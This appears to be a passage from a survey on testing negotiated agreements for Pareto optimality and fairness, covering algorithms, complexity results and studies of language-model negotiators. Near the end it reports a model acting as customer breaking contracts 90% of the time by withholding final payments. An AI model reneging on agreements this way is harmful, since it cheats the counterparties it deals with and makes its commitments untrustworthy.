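For two agents, a mediator can find all the Pareto-optimal contracts by sorting. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (Robu and Klein, 2025) gives an example with eight contracts. Agent 1 ranks them 3, 4, 5, 6, 2, 1, 7, 8 and agent 2 ranks them 6, 1, 4, 2, 5, 7, 3, 8. The mediator goes down agent 1's list and keeps a contract only if agent 2 prefers it to everything kept so far. It keeps 3 and 4, drops 5 because both agents prefer 4, and keeps 6. Since 6 is agent 2's favourite, it dominates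 everything lower on agent 1's list, so the optimal contracts are 3, 4 and 6.

This method needs only rankings, and the work grows only slightly faster than the number of contracts. But that number can be very large, since fifty yes-or-no clauses allow more than 10¹⁵ contracts.

### When the agents can pay each other

If the deal includes a payment, and each agent values money in proportion to the amount, the checker can ignore the price and look only at the total gain. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses this shortcut to score deals between buyers and sellers run by language models.

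Suppose a laptop is worth $900 to a buyer and costs the seller $600. Delivery can take from 1 to 10 days, and each day costs the buyer $5 in inconvenience but saves the seller $8. A right of return is worth $40 to the buyer and costs the seller $25. Each day of delivery time therefore adds $3 to the joint gain and a right of return adds $15, so the joint gain is largest with 10-day delivery and a right of return, at $300 + $30 + $15 = $345.

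Under a contract for one-day delivery at $750 with no returns, the buyer gains $145 and the seller $158, for a total of $303. That is $42 less than they would gain together from ten-day delivery with a right of return. At a price of $724, the second contract would give each of them $21 more than the first, so the first is not Pareto optimal.

A contract is strongly Pareto optimal if it maximizes the agents' total utility, or any weighted sum of their utilities with positive weights. If the price can move freely, a contract with less than the maximum total is not strongly Pareto optimal. But if a budget or a price cap prevents the agents from compensating each other, such a contract can still be optimal.

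In markets with several buyers and sellers, Liu and colleagues compare each deal with the largest gain that any pair could have made. A deal can then score badly because a different pair could have gained more, even if this buyer and seller couldn't have written a better contract.

### Searching for an improvement

A checker can't list every agreement when the decision space is continuous, but it can search for the best improvement. In a test that Harold Benson published in 1978, the checker looks for the feasible agreement y that maximises the total gain over the proposal x,

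(u₁(y) − u₁(x)) + … + (uₙ(y) − uₙ(x)), subject to uᵢ(y) ≥ uᵢ(x) for every agent i.

If the maximum is zero, nobody can gain unless somebody loses, so x is strongly Pareto optimal. If it is positive, the y that attains it dominates x and can replace it as the proposal. That y is strongly Pareto optimal, because anything that dominated it would have a larger total.

In the delivery example, where Thursday gives the supplier and the shop (5, 5) and Tuesday gives them (5, 8), Thursday fails because switching to Tuesday produces a total gain of 3. To test for weak optimality, the checker maximises the smallest gain instead. Thursday passes that test because the supplier can't gain anything. In both tests, changing the units of utility can change the size of a positive result, but not whether the result is zero.

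*Fractional Pareto-Optimality in Multiwinner Voting* (2026) applies this kind of test to committees, allowing improvements in which candidates hold fractions of a seat. All the quantities are linear, so a computer can run the test in *polynomial time*, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Convex costs also make the search manageable, because an agreement is the best overall if no nearby agreement is better.

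Without convexity, a search can stop too early. The two firms settling a product specification, for example, could find nothing better near x = −1, although x = 2 was better for both. Finding no improvement proves that an agreement is Pareto optimal only if the search rules out the whole decision space.

Rounding can also distort the result. On the line, a program that ignores losses of up to 0.0001 will wrongly reject x = 0, because in a move to x = 0.01 agent 1 loses only 0.0001 and agent 2 gains about 200 times as much.

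### Weights that prove a proposal optimal

A mediator can spare others this search by publishing positive weights for which its proposal maximises the weighted sum of utilities. Confirming that the proposal does so proves that it is strongly Pareto optimal.

If no such weights are found, the conclusion depends on the shape of the feasible set. *Fair Division Among Couples and Small Groups* (2025) proves that positive weights exist for every Pareto optimal point when the set is a *polytope*, a convex region with flat sides. For a polytope, then, proving that no such weights exist also proves that the proposal isn't optimal. For other sets, the absence of weights doesn't settle whether the proposal is optimal, since x = 0 on the line and the compromise contract worth (4, 4) are both optimal even though no positive weights support them.

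When agents can share goods in any proportion, the possible agreements form a polytope, and the search for weights is fast. Suppose agent 1 values a stock of flour at 4 and a stock of oil at 1, while agent 2 values them at 2 and 3. Agent 1 has the oil and agent 2 has the flour. Weights support this allocation only if each good is with the agent whose weighted value for it is higher, which requires w₁ ≥ 3w₂ for the oil and 2w₂ ≥ 4w₁ for the flour. No positive weights satisfy both conditions. The conflicting conditions can also be used to find a trade that benefits both agents, which here is to swap the two goods.

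With more agents, a contradiction corresponds to a cycle in which each agent passes something to the next. *Efficient Fair Division with Minimal Sharing* (2019) gives an algorithm that checks for such a cycle in time proportional to nm(n+m), for n agents and m goods. If no cycle exists, the allocation is Pareto optimal even when the agents can divide the goods.

### When the checker has only gradients

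To test for Pareto stationarity, the checker finds the shortest weighted average of the agents' gradients. For two gradients g₁ and g₂, the weight on g₁ is

β = g₂ · (g₂ − g₁) / ‖g₁ − g₂‖²,

except that a result below 0 becomes 0 and a result above 1 becomes 1. With more agents, a computer can find the weights by solving a small convex problem.

Suppose the gradients are g₁ = (2, 1) and g₂ = (−1, 1). Then g₂ − g₁ is (−3, 0), so β = 3/9 = 1/3. Weighting g₁ by 1/3 and g₂ by 2/3 gives (0, 1). Its length, called the *residual*, is 1, so the proposal isn't stationary. Moving in the opposite direction, (0, −1), lowers both agents' costs at a rate of 1 per unit of distance.

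If the gradients are (2, −1) and (−4, 2), the formula gives β = 30/45 = 2/3. The gradients sum to zero when weighted by 2/3 and 1/3, so the proposal is stationary. They point in opposite directions, so any change that helps one agent at first order hurts the other.

An interior proposal with a positive residual is not even weakly Pareto optimal. If the costs are convex, a zero residual is enough to show that an interior proposal is weakly Pareto optimal.

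Computed residuals are rarely exactly zero, but with convex costs a small residual γ still limits how much all the agents can gain from a nearby agreement. The tangent inequality implies that the weighted average of the agents' gains from moving a distance D is at most γD, so no agreement within that distance can lower every agent's cost by more than γD.

As with neural-network losses, though, γ depends on the units. Dividing agent 2's cost by 100 in the first example changes its gradient to (−0.01, 0.01) and reduces the residual from 1 to about 0.013. A checker that accepts any residual below 0.05 would pass the proposal, although the agents' preferences haven't changed and the same step would still help both.

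Scaling every gradient to length 1 before averaging fixes this. For two agents, the shortest weighted average of the unit gradients is their midpoint, and its length is the cosine of half the angle between them. This length ranges from 0 when the agents want to go in opposite directions to 1 when they want to go the same way. In the first example it is 0.585, whatever the units. Because the calculation uses only the gradients' directions, a checker can do it with the direction oracles that Gupta and colleagues use.

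The residual computed from unit gradients is misleading near a point where an agent's own gradient vanishes. Suppose the line extends beyond x = 1 and the proposal is x = 1.001. Both agents want to move left, so the unit residual is 1, its maximum, although the stationary agreement x = 1 is only 0.001 away. At x = 1, agent 2's gradient is zero and has no direction. Gupta and colleagues define the oracle's answer there as zero, so the residual jumps from 1 to 0. The ordinary residual is 0.002 at x = 1.001 and falls smoothly to zero as x approaches 1.

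One compromise is to divide each agent's cost by the difference between its cost at the disagreement point and its lowest possible cost. The residual then doesn't depend on the units and doesn't jump. But calculating it requires knowing more than directions, and the result still changes if someone replaces x² with x⁴.

### Objects that nobody can divide

Checking Pareto optimality can be hard even with two agents and complete information. Suppose agent 1 has a painting and agent 2 has four books. Both agents value the books at 3, 4, 6 and 9. The painting is worth 11 to agent 1 and 11.5 to agent 2.

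Agent 2 wants the painting, but agent 1 will trade it only for books worth at least 11, and agent 2 will give up books worth at most 11.5. No combination of these books is worth exactly 11, so the proposal is Pareto optimal. If the books were worth 3, 5, 6 and 8, agent 2 could offer the books worth 3 and 8 for the painting. The proposal is optimal exactly when the books cannot be split into two sets of equal value, and with 60 books there are about 10¹⁸ sets to consider.

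Aziz, Biró and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient Reallocation under Additive and Responsive Preferences*, use this construction to prove that the problem is coNP-complete. A better allocation is always a short proof that the proposed one fails, but no method can decide every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. *Three New Complexity Results for Resource Allocation Problems* (2008) had already proved the problem coNP-complete for groups of agents. Later papers credit that result to a 2009 article by de Keijzer and colleagues.

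Later work has shown where the difficulty begins. The table combines results from Aziz and colleagues and from Bu and Tao's *Fair and Efficient Allocations* (2026). It covers agents whose value for a set of objects is the sum of their values for each object.

| Agents | Objects | Difficulty of checking Pareto optimality |
|---|---|---|
| Any number | At most one each | Linear time |
| Any number | Two each | coNP-complete |
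| Two | Any number, any values | coNP-complete |
| Fixed number | Values are small whole numbers | Polynomial time |
| Any number | Every value is 0 or 1 | Polynomial time |
| Any number | Every value is 0, 1 or 2 | coNP-complete |

*Simultaneously Efficient Allocation of Indivisible Items Across Multiple Dimensions* (2026) points out that an allocation can come within a guaranteed fraction of the best possible welfare and still leave room for a Pareto improvement, so a welfare approximation guarantee doesn't establish Pareto optimality.

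Fairness makes the question harder. An allocation is *envy-free* if no agent prefers another agent's bundle to its own. De Keijzer and colleagues showed that deciding whether an envy-free and Pareto optimal allocation exists is, under standard assumptions, harder than any coNP-complete problem, because even checking a proposed allocation is hard. Bu and Tao proved that this remains true for some fixed number of agents. For two agents the problem is only NP-complete, because any envy-free allocation can be improved until it is Pareto optimal without creating envy.

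A mediator can still make its own proposals easy to check by choosing positive weights, giving each object to the agent with the highest weighted value, and publishing the weights. This method misses some optimal allocations. In the painting example, keeping the painting with agent 1 requires 11w₁ ≥ 11.5w₂, and keeping the books with agent 2 requires w₂ ≥ w₁. No positive weights satisfy both, even though the allocation is optimal. If the agents could share a book, agent 2 could trade the book worth 9 and two-thirds of the book worth 3 for the painting.

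Some indivisible problems don't have this gap. *Pareto-Optimal Linear Programming* (2025) proves that when a mediator pairs up members of two groups, such as workers and jobs, no blend of pairings can dominate a Pareto optimal one, so every Pareto optimal pairing has supporting weights.

Choosing convenient weights may also produce an allocation that some agent would reject because it already owned something better. Aziz and colleagues show that finding a Pareto optimal allocation becomes hard again if the mediator must respect what the agents already own. A mediator with a fast method for finding allocations that are both individually rational and Pareto optimal could test any proposal by treating it as the status quo and running the method. If nobody's utility rose, the proposal was optimal. A fast method would therefore provide a fast test of Pareto optimality, which almost certainly doesn't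 exist.

### Continuous costs that are not convex

Continuous problems can be just as hard. With only one agent, a local Pareto optimum is a local minimum of that agent's cost function. Ahmadi and Zhang (2020), in *On the complexity of finding a local minimizer of a quadratic function*, recall results from the 1980s showing that it is NP-hard to test whether a given point is a local minimum of a quadratic cost function under linear constraints.

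The difficulty can arise even at the origin. If the variables can't be negative and the function to minimize is x · Qx for some matrix Q, every slope at the origin is zero. The origin is a local minimum only if x · Qx is at least zero for every allowed x. Testing curvature in all directions is too strict because it includes directions the agents can't take, but checking only the allowed directions is NP-hard.

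Some cases are easier without constraints. *Complexity aspects of local minima and related notions* (2020) gives a polynomial-time test for local minima of cubic polynomials. For polynomials of degree four or higher, however, even deciding whether a local minimum exists is NP-hard.

These results are about the worst case, and particular proposals may have short proofs. For the two firms with cost 3x⁴ − 4x³ − 12x², one can check by multiplying out that

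3x⁴ − 4x³ − 12x² + 32 = (x − 2)²(3x² + 8x + 8).

The second factor is always positive, so the right side is never negative and no specification costs less than −32. This proves, without assuming convexity, that x = 2 is best for both firms. A mediator that finds such a proof can publish it with the proposal, even if the search took a long time.

### Measuring fairness

Individual rationality is the easiest condition to check, because each agent only has to compare the proposal with having no deal. The proposal fails if any agent truthfully reports that it would be better off without a deal. Passing is only weak evidence in favor of a particular proposal, since in a sale every price between the seller's minimum and the buyer's maximum passes.

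One can check whether a proposal x is the Nash solution without computing the solution first. For each alternative y, one divides each agent's gain at y by its gain at x and adds up the ratios. If the sum never exceeds the number of agents, x is the Nash solution. The ratios then average at most 1, so their product is also at most 1, and no y has a larger product of gains than x.

On the line, x = 0.5 passes this test. The proposal x = 0.25, where the gains are 0.9375 and 0.4375, fails because the sum reaches about 2.6 at y = 0.68. Failing the test proves that a proposal is not the Nash solution only if the feasible set is convex. For example, suppose the agents must choose among contracts worth (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) and cannot toss a coin to decide between them. The Nash solution is then (4, 4), but it fails the test because the sum at (10, 0) is 2.5.

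To measure how far a proposal falls short of the Nash solution, one can divide its product of gains by the largest possible product. Unlike distance from the Nash solution, this ratio doesn't depend on the units of utility, because a change of units multiplies both products by the same factor. At x = 0.25 the ratio is 0.73. With many agents, the ratio can be low even when each agent loses little. If ten investors each get 90 percent of their gain at the Nash solution, the ratio is only 0.35. Taking the tenth root gives 90 percent, which is more informative.

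For deals with payments, Liu and colleagues express each side's gain as a fraction of the largest joint gain, multiply the two fractions and then multiply by 4. The result is 1 only if the deal is efficient and splits the gain equally. A lower score can reflect inefficiency, an unequal split or both. For example, an equal split of 80 percent of the possible gain scores 0.64, as does an 80–20 split of all of it. Their paper therefore also reports the two faults separately. It counts a deal as nearly efficient if it lies within 0.05 of the frontier, and as both nearly efficient and fair if the product of the fractions is also at least 0.20. On the frontier, this accepts any split in which the smaller share is at least 28 percent.

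*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) measures efficiency as the sum of the agents' utilities divided by the largest possible sum. This ratio depends on where each utility scale starts. With two agents, an outcome that achieves 60 of a possible 100 scores 0.6, but adding 200 to each agent's utility for every outcome changes that score to 460/500 = 0.92. Measuring gains over the disagreement point avoids this problem.

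### Testing the rule behind the proposal

A single agreement can't show whether the mediator used a fair rule. Equal shares of a dollar might come from the Nash rule, the egalitarian rule or a rule that always divides by two. An auditor can distinguish these by changing the problem and running the mediator again.

- Swap the agents' positions, and the outcome should swap with them.
- State one agent's utilities in cents instead of dollars, and the agreement should stay the same.
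- Delete an option that the mediator didn't choose, and the agreement should again stay the same.

A single failed test proves that the rule violates the corresponding axiom, but a rule that passes every test may still fail on an untested problem. If the mediator gives different answers to the same question, as language models often do, each version needs many runs, because a single difference might be due to chance.

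Failing a test doesn't necessarily show unfairness. The egalitarian rule should fail the second test and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule should fail the third, so failing either one is evidence about which rule the mediator follows. Only the swap test detects behavior that all four standard rules forbid.

### When utilities are private or false

All these tests use the utilities the agents report, so a pass proves only that the agreement meets the conditions under those reported preferences. Suppose the laptop buyer falsely claims that each day of delay costs $10, hoping to get a lower price. Delay then seems to cost the buyer more than it saves the seller, so one-day delivery passes as efficient, even though it wastes $27 by the buyer's true values.

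In an experiment, researchers can compare agents' reports with their true private values because the researchers assigned those values. Albayaydh and Zhao did this in auctions where truthful bidding is each agent's best strategy. Two language models produced efficient allocations every time, but one bid its exact value in all 30 trials and the other did so in only one. An efficient outcome therefore doesn't show that the agents were truthful. Albayaydh and Zhao's system also checks each message against the negotiation rules before delivering it. This can stop an invalid offer but can't detect a plausible lie about what something is worth.

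Agents can show that a proposal isn't Pareto optimal without revealing their utility values. If someone suggests an alternative and every agent truthfully says that it is better, the proposal isn't even weakly Pareto optimal. Failing to find such an alternative doesn't prove that the proposal is optimal, because an agent may reject a real improvement in the hope of a bigger one, or nobody may think of the right alternative.

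Robu and Klein studied how a mediator can search more systematically by asking agents either what a contract is worth to them or which of two contracts they prefer. Their method assumes that most clauses interact with only a few others. The mediator identifies the clauses that link otherwise separate groups, tries every combination of those clauses and, for each one, optimises the groups separately. With one clause linking two groups of ten, this cuts the number of contracts to evaluate from 2,097,152 to 4,096.

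The number of questions the mediator needs depends on how the interactions are distributed among the clauses. In simulations with 50 yes-or-no clauses and 50 interactions, the mediator needed about 61,000 questions on average when a few clauses had most of the interactions, and about 807,000 when the interactions were random. Asking for comparisons rather than values took four to five and a half times as many questions.

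Comparing options within each group of clauses is not enough, because efficient parts can combine into an inefficient whole. Suppose two agents can make one change or none in each of two groups of clauses. The first group's change is worth (1, −3) to the agents, and the second's is worth (−3, 1). Neither change is dominated within its own group, but making both gives (−2, −2), which is worse for both agents than making neither. Robu and Klein's mediator therefore compares the combined contracts again at the end.

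Sometimes the mediator knows only how each agent ranks single objects. For this case, Aziz and colleagues ask whether an allocation is Pareto optimal for *some* utilities that fit the rankings, or for *all* of them. Suppose two agents both rank a house above a car and the car above a boat. Agent 1 has the house and agent 2 has the car and the boat. If both agents value the three objects at 5, 4 and 3, the allocation is optimal. But if agent 2 instead values the house at 9, both would gain by swapping everything. The allocation is therefore possibly optimal but not necessarily optimal. The paper gives polynomial-time tests for both properties, even though testing Pareto optimality with known utilities is coNP-complete.

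### A neural network that proposes Nash solutions

*Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar, 2026) trains a network to propose the Nash solution for two agents directly. The network takes each agent's disagreement point, budget and priorities as inputs. It is a diffusion model, which starts from random numbers and removes noise over 10 to 15 steps to produce a pair of utilities. In roughly the last third of the process, the program also pushes the pair towards a larger product of gains and keeps it above the disagreement point.

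They tested it on artificial problems and on records of two kinds of human negotiation. In CaSiNo, campers divide food, water and firewood, and in Deal or No Deal, two people divide books, hats and balls. The table gives the average product of gains as a percentage of its average at the Nash solution.

| Method | Artificial | CaSiNo | Deal or No Deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided network | 99.45 | 54.24 | 88.67 |
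| Guidance at every step | 59.29 | 45.66 | 88.12 |
| No guidance | 24.29 | 5.64 | 67.47 |
| Direct prediction of human outcomes | 40.10 | 0.03 | 61.83 |

The guided network did best on all three, and imitating people did badly on CaSiNo. But Singh and colleagues tuned the guidance separately for each data set using its test cases, which tends to inflate the scores. A ratio of averages can also hide individual problems on which the network did badly.

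Two of their other measures add little information. Every method scored 100 percent for individual rationality on both sets of human negotiations, so that measure did not distinguish between them. The distance to the frontier was zero on CaSiNo even without guidance, when the proposals clustered near zero utility for both agents. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that this measure penalises only points outside the frontier and misses those far inside it.

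The benchmark is also doubtful. The guidance treats the feasible set as a quarter of a disc with radius 1, whatever the agents are dividing. Dividing the guided network's product of gains by its percentage score gives a benchmark of 0.50 on both human data sets. This is the largest product possible on that quarter disc when both disagreement points are zero, and it occurs at utilities of about (0.71, 0.71). The scores therefore seem to measure closeness to this fixed point rather than to the Nash solution of each negotiation, in which case a program that always answered (0.71, 0.71) would score 100 percent.

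For a quarter circle with known disagreement points, a simple search along one curve can also find the Nash solution without a neural network. Finding out which utilities the agents can reach is the hard part. The network proposes utilities rather than an agreement, so a mediator would still have to find a division of the food, water and firewood that produces them, and there may not be one.

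## Do language-model agents reach Pareto optimal and fair agreements?

Language-model agents nearly always reach a deal. The model, the task and what the agents know about each other strongly affect whether they find the deals that would help both sides most and how evenly they share the gains.

### Reaching a deal

*Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) paired agents from two model families to negotiate job offers and supply contracts, and 96.2% of the 160 pairs agreed. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiate catering contracts, and 159 of 162 negotiations ended in a deal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain with copies of themselves over the size and price of an order, and 98.9% of the negotiations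 ended in a deal.

In 24 of the 159 catering deals (15.1%), a party could expect to do worse than with no deal. The contracts ran for 11 weeks, during which ingredient prices changed, food spoiled and deliveries went missing at random, and the agents had to work out what a contract was worth. Liang and Xu instead gave their agents the formula for each side's profit. Their three weakest models still accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-tier models and zero for the flagships.

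In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models at haggling over a price with a simulated opponent, including cases where no price would suit both sides. The leading models closed almost every possible deal but differed in how much of the gain they obtained, so deal rates are a poor measure of how well a current model bargains.

### Compromises that nobody puts to a vote

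Agreement is much less certain when three parties must all consent. In Ali (2026), *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, three copies of Qwen3-Next-80B each represented a group. One copy asked for a plan, another chose the only plan to be put to a vote, and all three voted. Every payoff was public, and a single "no" gave each group its fallback payoff.

In one game, the fallback was worth 41, 42 and 42 points to the three groups. The second representative asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60. The first representative, who controlled the ballot, instead offered one worth 77, 33 and 71, and the second vetoed it. Another available plan, worth 57, 47 and 50, would have given the first group more than the requested plan and still left all three groups better off than the fallback.

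Only 6 of 60 games ended in a plan that benefited everyone. When the proposer also saw how many groups each plan would benefit, the number rose to 31. Half of the available plans benefited everyone, so a proposer choosing at random would have offered one in about 30 games. The failures came from the proposer's offers, since all 37 mutually beneficial offers passed and the group that stood to lose vetoed all 83 of the others.

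Ali also compared voting rules, using GPT-4.1 in 12 games with conflicting interests. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, and each came at some group's expense. Under unanimity, only two of 24 passed, and both benefited every group. Every game contained a compromise that all three groups would have preferred to the fallback, so the 22 failed votes left them with a dominated outcome. Requiring unanimity protected each group from a loss, but it didn't make the agents look for a deal that would benefit all three.

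### Gains left on the table

Liu and colleagues tested five models on AgenticPay, their benchmark of 160 negotiations over online purchases, taxi rides, meals and apartments. Neither side sees the other's preferences. Each model's average deal produced between 57% (InternVL3-38B) and 67% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) of the largest possible joint gain.

With the maximum joint gain scaled to 1, a deal passes their two tests if its joint gain is at least 0.95 and the product of the two sides' gains is at least 0.20. Suppose a buyer and a seller could gain $100 between them. A contract that gives the buyer $80 and the seller $18 passes the first test but is too lopsided to pass the second, because the product is 0.80 × 0.18 = 0.144. A contract that gives each side $35 is even but fails both tests, because it wastes $30 and its product is only 0.1225. Even an equal split has to produce about 89% of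 the maximum to reach 0.20, so the second test penalises waste as well as imbalance.

At most 8.9% of any model's agreements were both near the Pareto frontier and balanced. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came near the frontier most often, in 21.2% of its agreements, but only 8.5% of its agreements met both criteria. GPT-5.4 came near the frontier in 14.5% of its agreements and met both criteria in 8.1%, so more than half of its near-frontier agreements were balanced.

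These averages exclude failed negotiations and deals that left one side worse off than no deal. When Liu and colleagues counted both as zero, the average joint gain fell from 0.57 to 0.29 for InternVL3 and from 0.67 to 0.54 for Gemini. Only 8.2% of InternVL3's negotiations and 0.6% of Gemini's timed out, so most of the drop seems to come from the loss-making deals.

Changing the random seed or the sampling temperature made little difference. The researchers also rescored the same contracts with other utility formulas, and the average product of gains stayed between 0.037 and 0.079, far below its maximum of 0.25. But the agents didn't renegotiate under the new formulas, so this result doesn't show how agents with different preferences would behave. The newest of the five models dates from March 2026.

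Li and colleagues used a stricter standard and found even fewer efficient deals. Their agents negotiated five issues with five options each, giving 3,125 possible contracts, and just one of the 154 deals was Pareto optimal. A contract can miss the frontier because of one trivial clause, so the value lost is more informative than the number of optimal deals. On average, the agents lost 20.5% of the available joint value. A random choice among the contracts acceptable to both sides would have lost 24.1%.

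On one of the five issues, both sides wanted the same option, just as an employer and a candidate might both prefer a March start. The agents missed that option in 76.6% of deals, about as often as if they had chosen at random. People make this mistake too, because they tend to assume the other side's interests oppose their own.

To test how well models infer their partners' priorities, the researchers showed a model the transcripts and gave it private priorities of its own. It identified a negotiator's top priority 66.6% of the time when its own priorities matched that negotiator's, and 51.6% of the time when they were reversed. Because the transcripts were the same in both cases, the difference shows that the model was partly projecting its own priorities onto the negotiator. Projection may explain missed trades between issues, but it hardly explains failures on the shared issue, where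 assuming that the other side wanted the same thing would have been correct.

Other results are far better. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used a job-offer exercise from business-school negotiation courses, in which preferences are private and there are several issues to trade. The table shows the average share of the largest possible joint gain that the agents achieved. The last column is for models given extra prompts that made them track the other side's preferences and plan each round.

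| Negotiators | Plain model | With added prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | 94.1% |
| Trained students | 87.4% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 86.0% |

GPT-5 is older than any of the proprietary models in AgenticPay, so model age alone can't explain the gap between 96% and 67%. The tasks differ in many ways. AgenticPay's include product images, and most involve choosing between several buyers, sellers or products. Zhu and colleagues also excluded models that couldn't reach a valid deal in this same job-offer exercise, which removed some weak negotiators. Still, their results show that a language model can find most of the joint gains without seeing the other side's preferences. Trained people leave gains unused too, as seen in the student figure from 23 pairs.

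### When the future is uncertain

In the catering study, the contracts were fairly efficient when there was no randomness, and some lay on the Pareto frontier. When there was a lot of randomness, the agents often agreed to deliveries that the supplier might be unable to make. In one high-randomness setting, only three of the nine model pairings produced contracts that benefited both sides on average.

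Such a contract can be better for both parties if it includes a clause that reduces the next payment after a missed delivery or lets the supplier substitute another dish. None of the agents included such a clause unless the prompt suggested it, and even then the contracts became barely more reliable.

Sajja and colleagues also wrote a simple program that starts with a high target, lowers it as the deadline approaches, and accepts any offer that meets the current target. The program does not reveal its private information, yet it found better contracts than the language models did, especially under high randomness. The comparison somewhat favors the program, because the researchers ran it with many minimum targets and plotted the best contracts it found, whereas each language-model result is an average of three contracts.

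All these values hold only if both sides keep to the contract. In games with ready-made contracts and a supplier that kept its promises, GPT-5.6 Sol, playing the customer, broke the contract 90% of the time, usually by withholding the last payment. The prompt had told it only to maximise its utility. Forbidding such breaches, or telling the models they would deal with the same partner again, cut the rate at which they were the first to break a contract to between 2.8% and 13.1%.

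### Does it help to know what the other side wants?

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate ten terms of a car sale, such as price, colour and warranty. Depending on the condition, neither, one or both of the agents received a ranked list of what mattered to the other. An agent's utility is 0 for its worst possible contract or for no deal, and 1 for its best possible contract.

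| Who knows the other's priorities | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | Sum | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer and hurt the seller. The agents' written reasoning shows that they understood the information, but the sellers used it to accommodate the buyer without asking for enough in return. For example, they would give up their preferred interior or model without getting a higher price. The final price depended much more on the first price anyone mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

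The rise in the sum may also be misleading, because these averages may cover only completed deals, as those in a second experiment do. If so, counting each failed negotiation as zero lowers the sum from 1.096 to about 0.95 when neither side is informed, and from 1.120 to 0.87 when only the seller is. Informing only the seller would then have made the pair worse off.

In the second experiment, informing both sides cut the average distance to the Pareto frontier from 0.084 to 0.053, but the distance to the Nash solution fell only from 0.240 to 0.228. The informed agents' deals were close to efficient but still well away from the Nash solution. Requiring each agent to state what it would give and what it wanted in return didn't bring deals closer to the frontier, and it raised the failure rate among informed agents from 13% to 20%.

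*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, in three games. It compared agents that had partial information with agents that knew everyone's exact values. In the trading game, two agents swap goods, and partial information means knowing which good the other values more. In the bargaining game, two agents set a price, and partial information means knowing only that some price would suit both. In the auction, three buyers and three sellers each name one price, and partial information means knowing only how the buyers rank by value and the sellers by cost. The trading and auction figures are shares of the maximum total gain. The bargaining score is 1 for an equal split and 0 for no deal.

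| Game | Model | Partial information | Exact values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Trade | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Trade | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Bargaining | GPT-6 Sol | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Bargaining | Grok 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

Exact information helped some models and harmed others. In the auction, where nobody could revise a price after submitting it, exact information encouraged buyers to bid too low and sellers to ask too much. If a buyer values a good at $80 and it costs the seller $40, a bid of $50 and an asking price of $70 prevent a trade that would gain them $40 in total.

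In the trading game, agents with exact information made more offers that increased their own gain but reduced the combined gain. Suppose agent A has two units of X and agent B has two units of Y. A values each unit of X at 2 and each unit of Y at 4, while B values them at 5 and 2. Trading both units of X for both units of Y gives A a gain of 4 and B a gain of 6. If A instead offers one X for both units of Y, A gains 6 and B gains 1, so the combined gain falls from 10 to 7.

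But the second trade is still Pareto optimal, because every other possible swap is worse for A or for B. The agents can't pay each other, so one can take a larger share only by changing which goods they swap. A fall in the total gain therefore doesn't prove that the deal is Pareto inefficient, and part of GPT-6 Sol's drop from 97.7% to 90.8% may come from trades that are more lopsided but still Pareto optimal.

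### Who gets the larger share?

The car deals favoured buyers, who got 65% of their maximum utility while sellers got 45%. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would make these percentages equal. When both agents knew each other's priorities, the gap widened to 73% for buyers and 42% for sellers. This information therefore made the deals more efficient but less fair by the Kalai-Smorodinsky standard.

Liang and Xu found that the division of the gain depends on who made the model. When models bargained with copies of themselves, buyers got on average 40% of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen. Since neither side was the more skilful model, the differences must come from how each model plays the two roles. Rubinstein's theory of alternating offers predicts an average of about 43% for buyers who have no private information, rather than half, because buyers were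 the less patient side in two of the study's four settings and sellers in only one. OpenAI's models came close to that prediction, and Qwen's were far above it.

A stronger model got a larger share of the gain against a weaker one from the same company, but strength didn't reliably predict which model would get more when the two came from different companies. In negotiations between different companies' flagship models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro took 67% of the gain as a buyer, while Qwen3-Max kept 27% as a seller.

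The prompt mattered even more. It gave both agents the rate at which each side's profit would shrink with delay, and these rates accounted for 90% of the variation in shares that the experiment produced. A firm can change its agent's share by giving it a different rate, regardless of how much profit the firm would really lose from delay.

### What even ideal bargainers would lose

Some inefficiency is unavoidable when preferences are private. In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied a buyer and a seller who each know only their own value for a good and cannot be sure that a trade would help both. They proved that no bargaining rules can guarantee every worthwhile trade unless an outsider contributes money or some traders expect to lose by taking part.

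Suppose the buyer's value v and the seller's cost c are independent and equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. Efficiency requires a trade whenever v is above c. The buyer will report v honestly if it pays c, because its report then affects only whether it trades, and it wants to trade exactly when v is above c. For the same reason, the seller will report c honestly if it receives v. But someone else must then cover the shortfall of v minus c, which is the entire gain from the trade. Other payment rules can also make honesty the best policy on average, but none that keeps every trader willing to take part has a smaller expected shortfall.

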